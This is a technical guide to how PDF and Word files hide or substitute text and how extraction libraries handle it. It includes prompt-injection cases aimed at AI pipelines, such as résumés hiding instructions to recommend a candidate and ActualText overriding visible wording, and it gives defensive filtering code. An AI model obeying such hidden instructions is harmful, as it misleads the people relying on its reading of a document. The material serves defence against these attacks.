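0 -20 Td  0 Tr  1 1 1 rg  % normal mode again, but the color is white
(sopentik) Tj
0 -20 Td  0 g  /GS0 gs    % black again; GS0 is a stored setting, opacity 0
(harvoqel) Tj
0 -900 Td  /GS1 gs        % full opacity, but far below the bottom edge
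(vintrasep) Tj
ET                        % end text
```

A viewer and an extractor both work through this list. At each "Tj", the viewer paints the letters with the current settings, while the extractor looks up which characters the codes stand for and records where they would go, so that it can later join them into words and lines. The extractor needs the font, size and position for this, but not the rendering mode, color or opacity. An extractor that ignores those three still returns the right text for an ordinary page, but for this page it returns all five strings.

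Text can also disappear because of instructions around it. In the next stream, "q" saves the current settings and "Q" restores them.

```
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 500 Td (quembrilo) Tj ET
q  1 1 1 rg  70 495 120 18 re f  Q        % paint a white box over the word

q  0 0 50 50 re W n                       % allow painting only in one corner
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 450 Td (dastuvek) Tj ET   % this word is outside that corner
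Q

/OC /Layer1 BDC                           % content that belongs to Layer1
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 400 Td (folmarit) Tj ET
EMC                                       % end of that content
```

To detect that "quembrilo" is invisible, an extractor would have to compare it with everything drawn after it on the page. The cover could also be an image. Careless redactions work the same way, with a black box covering a name that is still in the content stream. Wermelinger (2025) notes in the conference talk *Invisible Ink* that the PDF standard requires a redaction to remove all traces of the content.

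The word "dastuvek" is outside the *clipping path*, the outline that limits where later instructions can paint. To detect this, an extractor would have to work out the area inside the outline and check the word's position against it.

Whether a viewer shows "folmarit" depends on a setting stored elsewhere in the file. PDF layers, called optional content groups, are each either on or off, and a viewer hides any text, image or drawing whose group is off. Artifex's *Optional Content* lists maps, construction plans and multi-language documents among the ordinary uses of layers. An extractor that ignores the setting might return a manual's text in every language.

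### What the parser tests found

Eleven of the 25 PDF gaps that Liu and Ming confirmed involve hidden text. They tested each one on ten tools that can both draw a page and extract its text:

| How the file hides the text | Tools that returned it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Near-zero font size | 10 |
| Zero opacity | 10 |
| Extreme horizontal squeezing | 10 |
| Rendering mode 3 | 9 |
| White on a white page | 9 |
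| A shape painted on top | 9 |
| Rendering mode 7, which uses the letters as a clipping path | 9 |
| Zero-height text | 9 |
| Outside the clipping path | 8 |
| In a layer that is off | 6 |
| Off the page | 3 |

Most of the tools stopped only one method of hiding text, placing it off the page. That check takes little work because the extractor already has the coordinates. Checking for rendering mode 3 would be just as easy, since the mode is a single number, yet nine tools returned text hidden that way. A likely reason is that many scanned documents keep their searchable text in that mode.

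In the other 14 gaps, visible text comes out as different words, in a different order or as garbled characters.

| Tool | Hidden-text gaps (of 11) | Other gaps (of 14) | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| pypdf | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| MuPDF | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| PDFBox | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| pdfminer | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Poppler | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Anyone choosing an extractor for untrusted files should give the hidden-text column more weight than the total. pdfminer has a better total than MuPDF, but it returned all of the hidden text, while MuPDF stopped three hiding methods. pypdf did as badly as pdfminer on hidden text, and their totals differ by three points only because of reading order and fonts. Eight of the 14 gaps that don't involve hidden text use fonts with missing information, which affect accuracy more often than they help an attacker.

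Acrobat has the lowest score, but it is a desktop program that few pipelines call, and some of its good results on fonts came from exports that failed. It still returned text at zero opacity and near-zero size.

None of these visibility checks would catch a font that displays one letter but maps it to another, because the text is visible. Seven of the ten tools returned the false letters instead of the ones shown on the page.

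In June 2026, OneOffTech tested ten parsers in 13 configurations on one file containing seven techniques for hiding text. Every configuration extracted white, transparent and covered text except the form mode of LLMWhisperer, a cloud service. All the parsers except LLMWhisperer and PyMuPDF extracted clipped text.

The two tests largely agree on the libraries they both cover. PDFium and pdfminer returned every kind of hidden text that the tests have in common, and MuPDF dropped clipped text in both. pdfplumber, which Liu and Ming did not test separately, had the same results as pdfminer for all seven techniques, as expected for a pdfminer wrapper.

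The tests disagree on tiny text in two converters:

- Docling returned it in Liu and Ming's test. In OneOffTech's test, Docling returned it when it used PDFium to read the file, but not when it used its own parser, docling_parse. The choice of backend could account for the whole difference.
- LlamaParse dropped it in Liu and Ming's test and returned it in OneOffTech's, on both of the service tiers that the company tried. LlamaParse is a hosted service, so its behavior can change without the user installing anything. The two files may also have used different sizes. OneOffTech points out that there is no clear cutoff between text that is invisible and text that is merely tiny.

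A parser's version can matter as much as the choice of parser. LiteParse 1.5 returned tiny text, but LiteParse 2.0 did not. LiteParse also lets users set the smallest font size to keep, so they could choose either result.

### What each library lets a developer check

According to PyMuPDF's *Constants and Enumerations*, the TEXT_CLIP flag makes the library ignore characters that are entirely outside the page's media box or inside clipped areas. The flag is on by default for every standard type of text output, but a developer who passes custom flags without including it will turn it off. MuPDF's *Structured Text Options* lists the same behavior under the name "clip".

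The media box is the full sheet. A file can also define a smaller crop box, the part that viewers normally show. The documentation mentions only the media box, so a tester should put a marker string inside the media box but outside the crop box.

Both libraries can also restrict extraction to a rectangle. In PyMuPDF, a developer passes the rectangle to the main extraction method, get_text, through the "clip" argument, which works with every output format. Clipping is useful for cutting off margins in documents with a known layout, but it can't remove white text from the middle of a paragraph.

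For finer filtering, PyMuPDF also has get_texttrace, which returns the page's text as *spans*, or runs of characters with the same settings. According to PyMuPDF's documentation, each span includes its color, opacity, font size, position, rendering type, layer name, and a sequence number that gives its place in the page's painting order. Another method, get_bboxlog, lists everything on the page in that order, including images and filled shapes. If an image overlaps a span and has a higher sequence number, it probably hides the text.

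PyMuPDF's ordinary output has less detail. In *How to get text from layers (ocg)*, a MuPDF forum user asked why the library's most detailed JSON output had no layer information for the text. The trace includes the layer's name, but the developer still has to look up whether that layer is on. Rust programmers can also get per-character flags for filled, stroked and clipped text, according to Docs.rs' *mupdf 0.7.0*.

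The other libraries offer less, or leave more work to the developer:

- pdfminer.six attaches the font, size, position and color to each character, but not the opacity or the rendering mode. pdfplumber passes on the same information and adds methods to crop a page or filter its characters. That is enough to remove tiny and white text, but not text in mode 3.
- pypdf can call a function of the developer's own for every instruction in the content stream. The function can keep track of rendering mode, color and opacity, but the developer has to write all of that logic.
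- PDFium has functions that report a character's color and size and a text object's rendering mode, and it can extract text from a rectangle.
- Poppler's pdftotext can also limit extraction to a rectangle, but it has no switch for invisible text. The related command pdftohtml leaves out text in mode 3 unless the user adds the "-hidden" option.
- PDFBox lets a Java developer extend its text extractor and read the rendering mode and opacity as each character arrives. To get the color as well, the developer has to add the operators that set it.

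### A short filter and what it misses

A filter has to run while this information still exists. *CrackedPDFs* argues the same for attack detectors, because converting a PDF to plain text removes the evidence that some of the text was hidden. In its tests, PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, missed most attacks when it had only the extracted text. The benchmark's detector reads the content stream and counts off-page strings, white text, tiny fonts and uses of text rendering mode 3.

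The following function does something similar with PyMuPDF. It separates a page's characters into visible and hidden text and returns both.

```python
import pymupdf

def split_by_visibility(page):
    area = pymupdf.Rect(0, 0, page.cropbox.width, page.cropbox.height)
    shown, hidden = [], []
    for span in page.get_texttrace():
        invisible = (
            span["type"] == 3              # rendering mode 3
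            or span["opacity"] < 0.1       # transparent or nearly so
            or span["size"] < 2            # too small to read
            or min(span["color"]) > 0.95   # white or nearly white
        )
        for char in span["chars"]:
            off_page = pymupdf.Point(char[2]) not in area
            target = hidden if invisible or off_page else shown
            target.append(chr(char[0]))
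        shown.append("\n")
        hidden.append("\n")
    return "".join(shown), "".join(hidden)
```

The function checks each character's position because one span can include characters from different lines, and some may be off the page. The thresholds are judgment calls. In the first sample stream, the function should put "Invoice 4417" in the visible text and the other four strings in the hidden text.

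The function works better as a check than as a converter. The trace gives characters in file order and doesn't add the spaces that many PDFs leave out, so words may run together. If the function finds no hidden text, the pipeline can use the normal output of `get_text`. Otherwise, someone can read the hidden text before deciding what to do with it.

Several kinds of text would get past the filter or confuse it:

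- **Covered text.** The function would count "quembrilo" as visible. A developer could compare sequence numbers with get_bboxlog, but a transparent highlight also overlaps the text under it without hiding it.
- **Clipped text.** The trace has no field for clipping, so "dastuvek" would also pass. By default, get_text drops clipped characters. Words that appear in the trace but not in get_text's output therefore deserve a look.
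- **Colored backgrounds.** The function assumes that the page is white. It would hide a white heading on a dark banner, which a reader can see, and keep blue text on a blue panel, which a reader can't.
- **Layers.** The function doesn't check whether a layer is on.
- **Invisible characters.** Unicode has zero-width characters that take up no space at any font size or color. In OneOffTech's test, PyMuPDF and PDFium both passed them through, along with letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

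Reordered text gets past every rule based on visibility because all its letters are visible. Wermelinger gives the example of a résumé that displays an ordinary sentence about prompt engineering. The file places the sentence's letters one by one, in an order that first spells out an instruction to recommend the candidate and then some leftover words. Extracting text by position instead of file order would help. PyMuPDF's get_text has a "sort" option that orders blocks from top left to bottom right, but it doesn't reliably handle pages with several columns.

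### Why not drop all invisible text

The main reason is scanned pages, whose searchable text is an invisible layer produced by OCR. PyMuPDF's *Recipes* recommends adding such a layer when a scan yields no text, and suggests using OCRmyPDF.

The OCR layers in scanned PDFs hide text with the same techniques that attackers use. PyMuPDF's documentation uses these layers as its example of mode 3 text, and OneOffTech describes them as transparent text. OCR text can also sit underneath the page image, which makes it covered text. A filter therefore can't separate scans from attacks by the hiding technique alone.

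At least one converter has dropped legitimate text layers. PyMuPDF4LLM, a Markdown converter from the makers of PyMuPDF, ignores fully transparent text by default. The "ignore_alpha" setting makes it keep that text, but according to the documentation it works only when the converter's layout mode is off. A bug report on the MuPDF forum, *To_markdown only producing header tags (and no text), to_json produces correct text*, shows the effect on PDFs with transparent text layers. For one file, the layout code returned no characters in its JSON text boxes. After the reporter changed the code to keep invisible text, it returned 45,204, and the Markdown output grew from 4,036 characters to 50,991. The output for a second file grew only from 2,523 to 2,616.

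Keeping the invisible text and labeling it is a better default. Unstructured, a converter that uses pdfminer for some PDFs, has moved in this direction. A code change shown on SemanticDiff checks how much of each piece of text is invisible and marks the piece as properly extracted only if that share is trivial. The test file is a scanned page with one line of real text at the bottom, and pdfminer returns that line along with a rough OCR version of the scan. Treating the whole page as either a scan or a normal page would mishandle part of its text.

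A reasonable policy treats hidden text differently depending on the rest of the page. If a page has normal visible text and an extra hidden sentence, the pipeline can hold back the sentence and lose very little. If one image fills the page and nearly all the text is invisible, the page is probably a scan, and the text is worth keeping in some form.

An attacker can exploit that exception by putting a picture of a harmless letter on the page and adding an invisible text layer with different wording. For untrusted files, discarding the existing layer and running OCR on the image again is safer. Wermelinger rates this as very slow and very costly compared with checking for particular hiding techniques, so it makes sense to limit it to pages that look like scans.

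New OCR can also be more accurate. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared two conversions of the same document and found errors in the PDF's own text layer. The researchers had to settle disagreements by checking the printed page. Dunham (2026), in *Showing What is Hidden*, warns that old OCR layers can also leak data and produce search errors.

### Annotations and form fields

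PDF stores each comment, text box and form field as an *annotation*, a separate object that the page refers to, rather than in the page's content stream. A sticky note, for example, has a rectangle for its icon, an author's name and the text of the comment. The reader may see only the icon until they click it. A form field is stored similarly, but its value is usually visible on the page.

An extractor that reads only the content stream will therefore miss both sticky notes and the answers in a completed form. Leaving out sticky notes matches what the reader sees, but leaving out the answers is a serious omission because the output will still have the printed questions.

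The main text functions of pdfminer.six, pdfplumber, pypdf, PDFium and PDFBox leave out annotations and form values, but a developer can get them separately. PDFBox and pypdf have functions for reading form fields, pdfplumber lists a page's annotations, and PDFium has annotation functions. With pdfminer.six, the developer has to read the annotation objects directly.

MuPDF and Poppler normally process what annotations draw on the page along with the page itself, so their output usually includes the values of filled form fields. It usually omits the text of a closed sticky note, because the page shows only an icon. PyMuPDF's *Index* lists a separate method for reading an annotation's text. The library treats annotations, links and form fields as separate types of object, so looping over the annotations won't return form values.

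Annotations can also be hidden, using flags that mark them as not for display. PyMuPDF exposes these flags, and code that collects annotations should check them, or it may bring back text that the ordinary extraction left out. Before relying on any of these libraries for forms, a tester should check what it extracts from a file with a different marker in each of a form field, a sticky note and an annotation with the hidden flag.

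### The libraries side by side

For a new Python pipeline that takes files from strangers, PyMuPDF is the most practical choice, because it already drops clipped and off-page text and one method returns most of the data a filter needs. It is available under the AGPL or a paid commercial license, which may rule it out for some products. pdfplumber is an easier way to filter out tiny and white text. No library here is safe at its default settings, so keeping an existing one is also reasonable if the pipeline adds a visibility check.

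In the table, the hidden-text counts come from Liu and Ming's test, and the result for pdfplumber comes from OneOffTech's.

| Tool | Default behavior | Available option | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdfminer.six | Returned all 11 kinds of hidden text; leaves out form values | Color, size and position of each character | No opacity or rendering mode |
| pdfplumber | Same results as pdfminer; leaves out form values | Crop and filter methods; list of annotations | Same as pdfminer.six |
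| pypdf | Returned all 11; leaves out form values | A custom function for every instruction; form-field reader | Developer has to track all settings |
| PyMuPDF | MuPDF returned 8 of 11; drops clipped and off-page text; usually includes form values | Color, size, opacity, rendering type, layer name and painting order | Background color and layer status need extra code |
| PDFium | Returned all 11; leaves out form values | Color, size and rendering mode; extraction from a rectangle | Covered and clipped text |
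| Poppler | Returned 9 of 11; usually includes form values | Extraction from a rectangle; pdftohtml omits mode 3 | No switch for white, tiny or transparent text |
| PDFBox | Returned all 11; leaves out form values | Custom extractor can read rendering mode, opacity and color | Covered and clipped text; needs Java code |

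## Replacement text in tagged PDFs: ActualText and image descriptions

A PDF can also use the ActualText property to supply different wording for visible text. Some extractors return this wording in place of the drawn text and others ignore it, so two converters can get different words from the same sentence.

### Tags and marked content

A content stream places shapes on a page without recording which of them form a heading or a paragraph. A *tagged PDF* adds that information in a *structure tree*, a hierarchy of elements (tags) such as H1, P and Figure. The web standards body W3C says in its accessibility guidance, *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, that the tree is separate from the visible content and that each has pointers to the other.

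The pointers rely on *marked content*. The operator BDC starts a marked stretch of the page and EMC ends it. Most stretches have a number, the MCID, which the tree uses to refer to them:

```
Page content                                        Structure tree
/H1 << /MCID 0 >> BDC  (Pump manual) Tj  EMC        Document
/P  << /MCID 1 >> BDC  (Check the seal.) Tj  EMC      H1 -> MCID 0
/Artifact BMC  (Maximum pressure 80 psi) Tj  EMC      P  -> MCID 1
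```

The last line is a page footer, which is not in the tree, so a converter that follows only the tree would lose the pressure limit. The PDF term for such content is *artifact*, and the PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* gives page numbers and running headers and footers as examples.

The tree also has its own reading order. OneOffTech recommends using it to recover the sequence the author intended, which should help with multi-column pages. But according to the glossary, an author can set this order without regard to the layout, so in a file from a stranger, the tree can be as misleading as the content stream.

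### What the two properties are for

Adobe's PDF Reference 1.7 defines ActualText as text "equivalent to what a reader with sight would see". It replaces the content rather than describing it. VeryPDF's *Replacement Text* reproduces the relevant page of the reference. According to the PDF Association's *PDF 1.7*, the first ISO standard for PDF is technically identical to Adobe's document.

*Alternate text*, which PDF stores under the name Alt, describes something that isn't text. A photograph might have the Alt value "A cat asleep on a keyboard". If a heading is a picture of the words "Cats and Dogs", its ActualText should be "Cats and Dogs".

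ActualText has several ordinary uses:

| Situation | What the page shows | ActualText | Likely output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligature in an unusual font | One joined shape for "ffi" | ffi | A wrong or missing character |
| Old German hyphenation | "Druk-" and "ker" on two lines | "c" in place of "k-" | Druk-ker |
| Gap with no space character | Missing space | "Missing" plus a space | Missingspace |
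| Decorative first letter | A picture of "T", then "he beginning" | T | he beginning |
| Scan with an OCR error | An image of the correct word | The correct word | The OCR error |

The ligature and hyphenation cases come from Adobe's reference. The PDF Association added the missing-space case in *14. Document interchange*, its corrections to the current standard. They also fix the hyphenation example, where the standard had misspelled ActualText as two words. The decorative letter is from the association's *Use of ActualText on Figure structure elements* (2026), and the scan is from *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors*.

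A PDF can have ActualText on a tag in the structure tree or directly on marked content. Marked content doesn't need a tree, so an untagged PDF can have ActualText too. Adobe's reference leaves programs some choice about using properties such as ActualText. In VeryPDF's copy, the passage on tagged PDF says only that they "may affect" the characters that some programs work with.

### One visible word, two extracted words

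In the following stream, ActualText replaces one word of a visible sentence:

```
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 700 Td
(Payment is ) Tj
/Span << /ActualText (overdue) >> BDC    % replacement starts
(settled) Tj                             % the word on the page
EMC                                      % replacement ends
(.) Tj
ET
```

The page shows "Payment is settled", and an extractor that ignores ActualText returns that sentence. An extractor that applies ActualText replaces everything drawn between BDC and EMC with it and returns "Payment is overdue." Based on Liu and Ming's tests, pypdf should return "settled" and MuPDF "overdue".

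A hidden-text filter has nothing to remove here. The word "settled" is black, opaque, a normal size and on the page. No instruction draws the word "overdue", so it has no color, size or position for the filter to check.

A hidden-text filter can wrongly pass the page. PyMuPDF's get_texttrace records the characters drawn on the page, so a check based on it should find only the drawn word, "settled", and report no hidden text. If the pipeline then calls get_text for its final output, the model receives the ActualText, "overdue".

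Wermelinger's talk applies this trick to a résumé. The page shows a line about experience in software design, and ActualText replaces it with a request to promote the candidate and award a high score. In the talk's redaction example, the visible line has a first name and a phone number, and its ActualText also includes the person's surname and job title. Deleting only the drawn words leaves those details in the file.

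### Which tools apply ActualText

Liu and Ming tested ActualText on a whole span of text and on individual characters. The same five tools applied it in both tests:

| Type of tool | Applied ActualText | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that draw pages and extract text | MuPDF, Poppler, Xpdf, PDFium, PDFBox | PDF.js, Ghostscript, Adobe Acrobat, PDF Expert, Foxit |
| Text-extraction pipelines | None | pypdf, pdfminer, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling, Unstructured |
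| Applications for running models locally | None | Ollama, LM Studio |

MuPDF did better than pdfminer on hidden text but does worse here, which complicates the choice of library. A team that switches from pdfminer to PyMuPDF to reduce hidden text will introduce this problem unless it also changes a setting.

The six pipelines probably produced clean results because they don't support ActualText, not because they have a safety check. Liu and Ming give this explanation for the built-in extractors in Ollama and LM Studio. A pipeline built on PyMuPDF, PDFium or PDFBox could behave differently, and hosted products can too. When the researchers padded their files to 120 pages, Gemini's web chat was vulnerable to all three attacks that override visible text, two of which use ActualText.

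MuPDF can be set to ignore ActualText, either with the text option "ignore-actualtext" or with a flag in code. A Ghostscript bug report from September 2024, *Erroneous StructureTree interpretation*, shows why someone might want this. A page displayed "Your document is P1% aligned with OSHA standards", but its ActualText had "82.35%" in place of "P1%", and MuPDF returned that figure. One developer concluded that MuPDF was following the standard and suggested an option to ignore ActualText, and another agreed that the option would make sense. The mismatch looks more like a template error than an attack, and the replacement may well have been the correct figure.

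The surest way to check Poppler, PDFBox and anything built on them is to use a test file with one marker string in the ActualText of a structure-tree tag and a different one in the ActualText of marked content. A tool may handle the two differently, and Liu and Ming tested only marked content, while the MuPDF bug involved the structure tree.

PDFium used to ignore ActualText when the current font had no mapping for the replacement's characters. The developers removed this check and explained why in PDFium's *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*. They thought its purpose might have been to stop deceptive files, but an attacker could get around it by adding the mappings to the font, and it was blocking legitimate replacements. Their reasoning is sound for a browser, where accurate copying and accessibility matter most, but the change also means that PDFium now accepts more replacement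 text in pipelines that read untrusted files.

### Markdown stored in ActualText

In *A PDF that changes based on who is reading* (2026), Gaud describes a project that improves extraction by storing a Markdown version of the text in ActualText, which leaves the page's appearance unchanged. An extractor that applies ActualText then returns number signs before headings and hyphens before list items, so the model gets the document's structure along with its words. The extra text increases the size of most files by less than 10%.

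Gaud uploaded such files to ChatGPT and Claude and asked each to copy the raw text character for character. Both returned Markdown that matched the stored text exactly, including formatting choices that layout analysis would be unlikely to reproduce. This match is better evidence than the Markdown alone, which Gaud acknowledges is inconclusive because a model can infer headings by itself and Docling can produce Markdown from an ordinary PDF. A marker string placed only in ActualText would have been a cleaner test.

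In the Hacker News discussion *A PDF that changes based on how its read*, one reader objected to the title because the page looks the same to everyone and only the extracted text changes. Another asked whether the method could carry malicious instructions for AI. It could, because the extractor doesn't check that the stored Markdown matches the page, so a rewritten contract would reach the model in the same way as a faithful version.

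A file can also become misleading by accident. If someone edits the visible text with a tool that doesn't update ActualText, the model will keep getting the old version. Putting Markdown in ActualText may also make the file less accessible. The Markdown symbols aren't on the page, so they don't fit the standard's definition of ActualText, and a screen reader might read them aloud. According to the PDF Association's glossary, assistive software also may not announce a heading as a heading when its tag has ActualText.

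### Image descriptions

W3C recommends that each meaningful image in a tagged PDF have a text description in its tag's Alt entry. The description is normally in the structure tree, so an extractor that reads only the content stream will miss it. PDFium and PDFBox have functions that return an element's description, and pdfplumber includes descriptions when it lists a page's structure tree, but a developer has to request the descriptions explicitly.

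Converters that produce structured output are more likely to include image descriptions automatically. In a sample from IDRsolutions' *Extract Content as JSON, HTML, XML and more*, the Java library JPedal writes the description "PDF Association Logo" into the "alt" attribute of an HTML image. Adobe's conversion service also keeps alternate text, according to the company's *PDF to Markdown*. In Markdown, an image's description goes in square brackets after an exclamation mark.

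Both formats label the description if the pipeline keeps the markup. A later step that converts the output to plain text may delete the description or leave it among the paragraphs as an ordinary sentence. The same can happen to image descriptions in Office files.

An image description is easier to handle safely than ActualText because it adds text without replacing any. OneOffTech points out that descriptions provide a figure's content without the pipeline having to render it, which can save a lot of work on reports full of charts. But a sighted reader doesn't normally see the description, so they won't notice if it gives a false sales number. A reasonable default is to keep the description with a plain label, such as "Image description supplied by the file", and to check the image itself before relying on the description's numbers.

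### Choosing how to handle ActualText

Applying ActualText is usually the right choice for documents that an organization prepared itself. It probably corrects real errors, and it brings the output closer to what a colleague's screen reader announces. A blind reader relies on that wording rather than the visible page, so an assistant that answered from different wording would serve them badly.

Ignoring ActualText is the simplest choice for files from strangers, but it makes text extraction less accurate for ligatures, decorative letters, corrected scans and fonts with missing character information. Fonts can also still introduce false text, since all six pipelines that ignored ActualText returned false letters when a font's character table didn't match its shapes.

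A converter that applied only short replacements would preserve most ordinary uses of ActualText, which involve a few characters or a single word, but it could still pass on false text. In Hosny (2018), *add an option to PDF export dialog to do ActualText per word*, LibreOffice's developers discussed a setting that would write ActualText word by word. A one-word limit would stop Wermelinger's résumé line and, unfortunately, most of Gaud's Markdown, but it would not stop "overdue" from replacing "settled", or a one-digit replacement from turning $1,000 into $7,000. A rule that compares lengths would also miss the change from "settled" to "overdue", because both words have seven letters.

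A pipeline can keep more of the benefit by comparing the replacement with the drawn text. With PyMuPDF, it can extract each page twice, using the value that the MuPDF programming reference gives for the flag:

```python
import pymupdf

IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT = 2048   # FZ_STEXT_IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT in MuPDF

def read_both_ways(page):
    flags = pymupdf.TEXTFLAGS_TEXT
    replaced = page.get_text("text", flags=flags & ~IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT)
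    drawn = page.get_text("text", flags=flags | IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT)
    return replaced, drawn
```

The pipeline should expand ligatures and remove spaces, line-end hyphens and Markdown symbols before it compares the results. If they match, it can keep the version with replacements. If they still differ, it can use the drawn text until a person checks the page. Such pages may be rare. Liu and Ming's file scanner flagged overrides through ActualText or font tables in 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web.

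The comparison is least useful for the content that most needs ActualText. A decorative letter drawn as a graphic has no text to compare with its ActualText, and a corrected scan has only the OCR error. An attacker can also defeat the comparison with a font that displays "settled" but maps its characters to "overdue". Both extractions would then return "overdue", and the pipeline would have to run OCR on an image of the page to find the difference.

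## Comments, revisions and hidden text in Office files: what the parsing libraries return

When someone hides a sentence in Word or a row in Excel, the program saves that choice as a property next to the content. A filter can check this property, whereas in a PDF it has to infer from color, size or position that a reader can't see the text. The common parsing libraries return the hidden content anyway. Several have a *visibility-aware option*, a setting or output field that lets the caller drop or label text according to whether the usual program displays it, but the caller normally has to ask for it.

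### Where a Word file keeps each kind of text

The main text of a Word file is in a part called word/document.xml. Word divides each paragraph into *runs*, which are stretches of text with the same formatting. The paragraph below has a tracked deletion, a tracked insertion and a hidden sentence. (The sample leaves out the attributes that preserve spaces.)

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t>The tenant may </w:t></w:r>
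  <w:del w:id="1" w:author="Landlord" w:date="2026-11-02T09:00:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>not </w:delText></w:r>
  </w:del>
  <w:r><w:t>sublet the flat</w:t></w:r>
  <w:ins w:id="2" w:author="Landlord" w:date="2026-11-02T09:00:00Z">
    <w:r><w:t> with written consent</w:t></w:r>
  </w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t>.</w:t></w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t> The deposit is not refundable.</w:t>
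  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The w:del and w:ins elements wrap the runs that a reviewer deleted or inserted, and record the reviewer's name and the date. Deleted text goes in w:delText, and inserted text stays in the ordinary w:t element. The w:vanish property hides the run it applies to. The standard's definition, reproduced in docx4java's *vanish (Hidden Text)*, allows programs to offer a setting that shows hidden text, and Word has one.

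A crude script that collects every w:t element would return the inserted words and the hidden sentence but not the deleted word. It could also return some text boxes twice because Word, as Li notes, can save the same text once for current programs and again as a fallback for older ones.

Other kinds of text have their own parts:

| Content | Part of the file | Normal display |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | word/comments.xml, with anchors in document.xml | In the margin or a side pane, or only as an icon |
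| Headers and footers | word/header1.xml, word/footer1.xml and so on | On the page |
| Footnotes and endnotes | word/footnotes.xml, word/endnotes.xml | On the page |
| Title, author and similar properties | docProps/core.xml | Not on the page |

In a Word file, document.xml identifies the text a comment refers to with a marker on each side and a reference after them. The comment itself is stored in a separate file, so a converter that reads only document.xml will miss it. Word displays a header only if the document body refers to its file, so a converter that opens every header file may return text that Word never displays.

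### One sentence, four readings

Leaving the hidden sentence aside, a converter can read the tenant's clause in four ways:

| Treatment of the changes | Extracted text | Can the tenant sublet? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them | The tenant may sublet the flat with written consent. | Yes, with consent |
| Reject them | The tenant may not sublet the flat. | No |
| Keep everything, without labels | The tenant may not sublet the flat with written consent. | No, apparently not even with consent |
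| Drop both the insertion and the deletion | The tenant may sublet the flat. | Yes, without conditions |

Word's Simple Markup view shows the text with changes accepted and a line in the margin, so extracted text that accepts the changes matches what most people see when they open the file. The All Markup view also shows deleted words, but with a strikethrough. Extracted text that includes deleted words without labeling them loses the strikethrough, which is the only sign that a word such as "not" is marked for deletion.

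The last reading is the most dangerous because neither version of the contract gives the tenant an unconditional right to sublet. python-docx, the usual Python library for Word files, returns this reading. Its paragraph.text property joins the text of the runs and links directly inside the paragraph. Inserted and deleted runs are one level down, inside w:ins and w:del, so the property skips both.

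Li also lists tracked insertions among the visible content that Word extractors drop. According to Vaquill's *How to Write Real Word Tracked Changes in Python* (2026), a guide from a legal software company, users asked for revision support in December 2016. That request and two proposed implementations were still open in July 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / python-openxml/python-docx issues and pull requests* lists an issue titled "paragraph.text is missing text" with the label "revision-marks".

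Converters can also restore text that was deleted from a real contract. In Apache Tika bug report *TIKA-2036*, a clause should have read "(Intentionally omitted)", but Tika's output included most of the deleted text and showed the agreement as governed by New York law.

That clause also had a nested change, in which someone deleted the word "Arizona" after it had been inserted. UseJunior's *Inserted and deleted run content*, a set of test results for Word libraries, gives the expected behavior: accepting all changes removes the deleted word, and rejecting them all removes the whole insertion. A term that one side offered and the other struck out therefore appears in neither version, and only a converter that keeps all changes will return it.

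### What python-docx and docx2python return

Most scripts built on python-docx loop over document.paragraphs and collect each one's text. According to python-docx's *Document objects*, that list omits whole paragraphs inside revision marks, and the separate list of tables omits tables inside such marks. A long inserted clause can therefore be missing from the extracted text, with no blank line in its place.

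The same loop misses visible text in tables, headers, footers, text boxes and footnotes. Tables are available through the list of tables or the iter_inner_content method, which returns paragraphs and tables in document order. Headers and footers are available through document.sections, but text boxes and footnotes require reading the XML. In Li's sample of real Word files, 24% had headers, 13% had footnotes and 12% had text boxes.

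python-docx doesn't include comments in the paragraph text, but version 1.2.0 provides them in a document.comments collection. Vaquill's guide, which says that python-docx has no comments interface, is out of date. The similarly named document.core_properties.comments is an unrelated description of the file, stored in its metadata.

In python-docx, a paragraph's text includes hidden runs in the same form as visible ones. To separate them, a caller has to check each run's font.hidden property. python-docx's *Text-related objects* lists True, False and None as its possible values. None means that the run inherits its visibility from its styles.

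docx2python starts from a much broader selection. It extracts headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes, properties and comments as well as the body, which makes it a better first choice for manuals whose warnings sit in the footer. It also means that a caller who wants only the page has to leave some of the returned fields out. Breadth doesn't guarantee completeness, since Li still found four kinds of visible text missing from its default output.

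Each run in docx2python has a text field and an html_style field, which callers can use to find text with particular formatting. Before relying on html_style to detect hidden text, a developer should test it on a file with a marker string in a hidden run. The tenant sentence is also a good test for this or any other library, because each way of handling its revisions produces a different output.

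Developers who want to keep python-docx can resolve the revisions first. The add-on docx-revisions can return a paragraph's original text, or accept or reject every change and save a clean copy. A pipeline can run it on a copy of the upload and then open the result with python-docx, which will no longer have any wrappers to skip. Developers can also convert the file with LibreOffice, but UseJunior rates several of LibreOffice's accept and reject outcomes as passing with differences, so the output is worth checking.

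### Pandoc's three settings

Pandoc has the clearest option for tracked changes. Its "--track-changes" setting takes one of three values and applies only to Word files:

| Setting | Insertions | Deletions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept (default) | Kept as normal text | Dropped | Dropped |
| reject | Dropped | Kept as normal text | Dropped |
| all | Kept with a label | Kept with a label | Kept with a label |

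With "all", the labels include the author and time of each change. In Markdown, the tenant sentence comes out roughly like this:

```
The tenant may [not]{.deletion author="Landlord" date="2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"}
sublet the flat [with written consent]{.insertion author="Landlord"
date="2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"}.
```

A comment's text appears just before the words it refers to. In an example from Pandoc's test files, a labeled span containing "I left a comment." appears in the middle of the sentence "I want some text to have a comment on it". A reply gets a second span with its own author and date.

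Plain text has no way to write these labels, so "all" with plain-text output should give the third reading in the table above, with comments running straight into the sentences around them. Markdown, HTML and pandoc's JSON format can keep the labels, but chunking may still separate a label from its text, especially in a long deleted passage where the label comes at the end.

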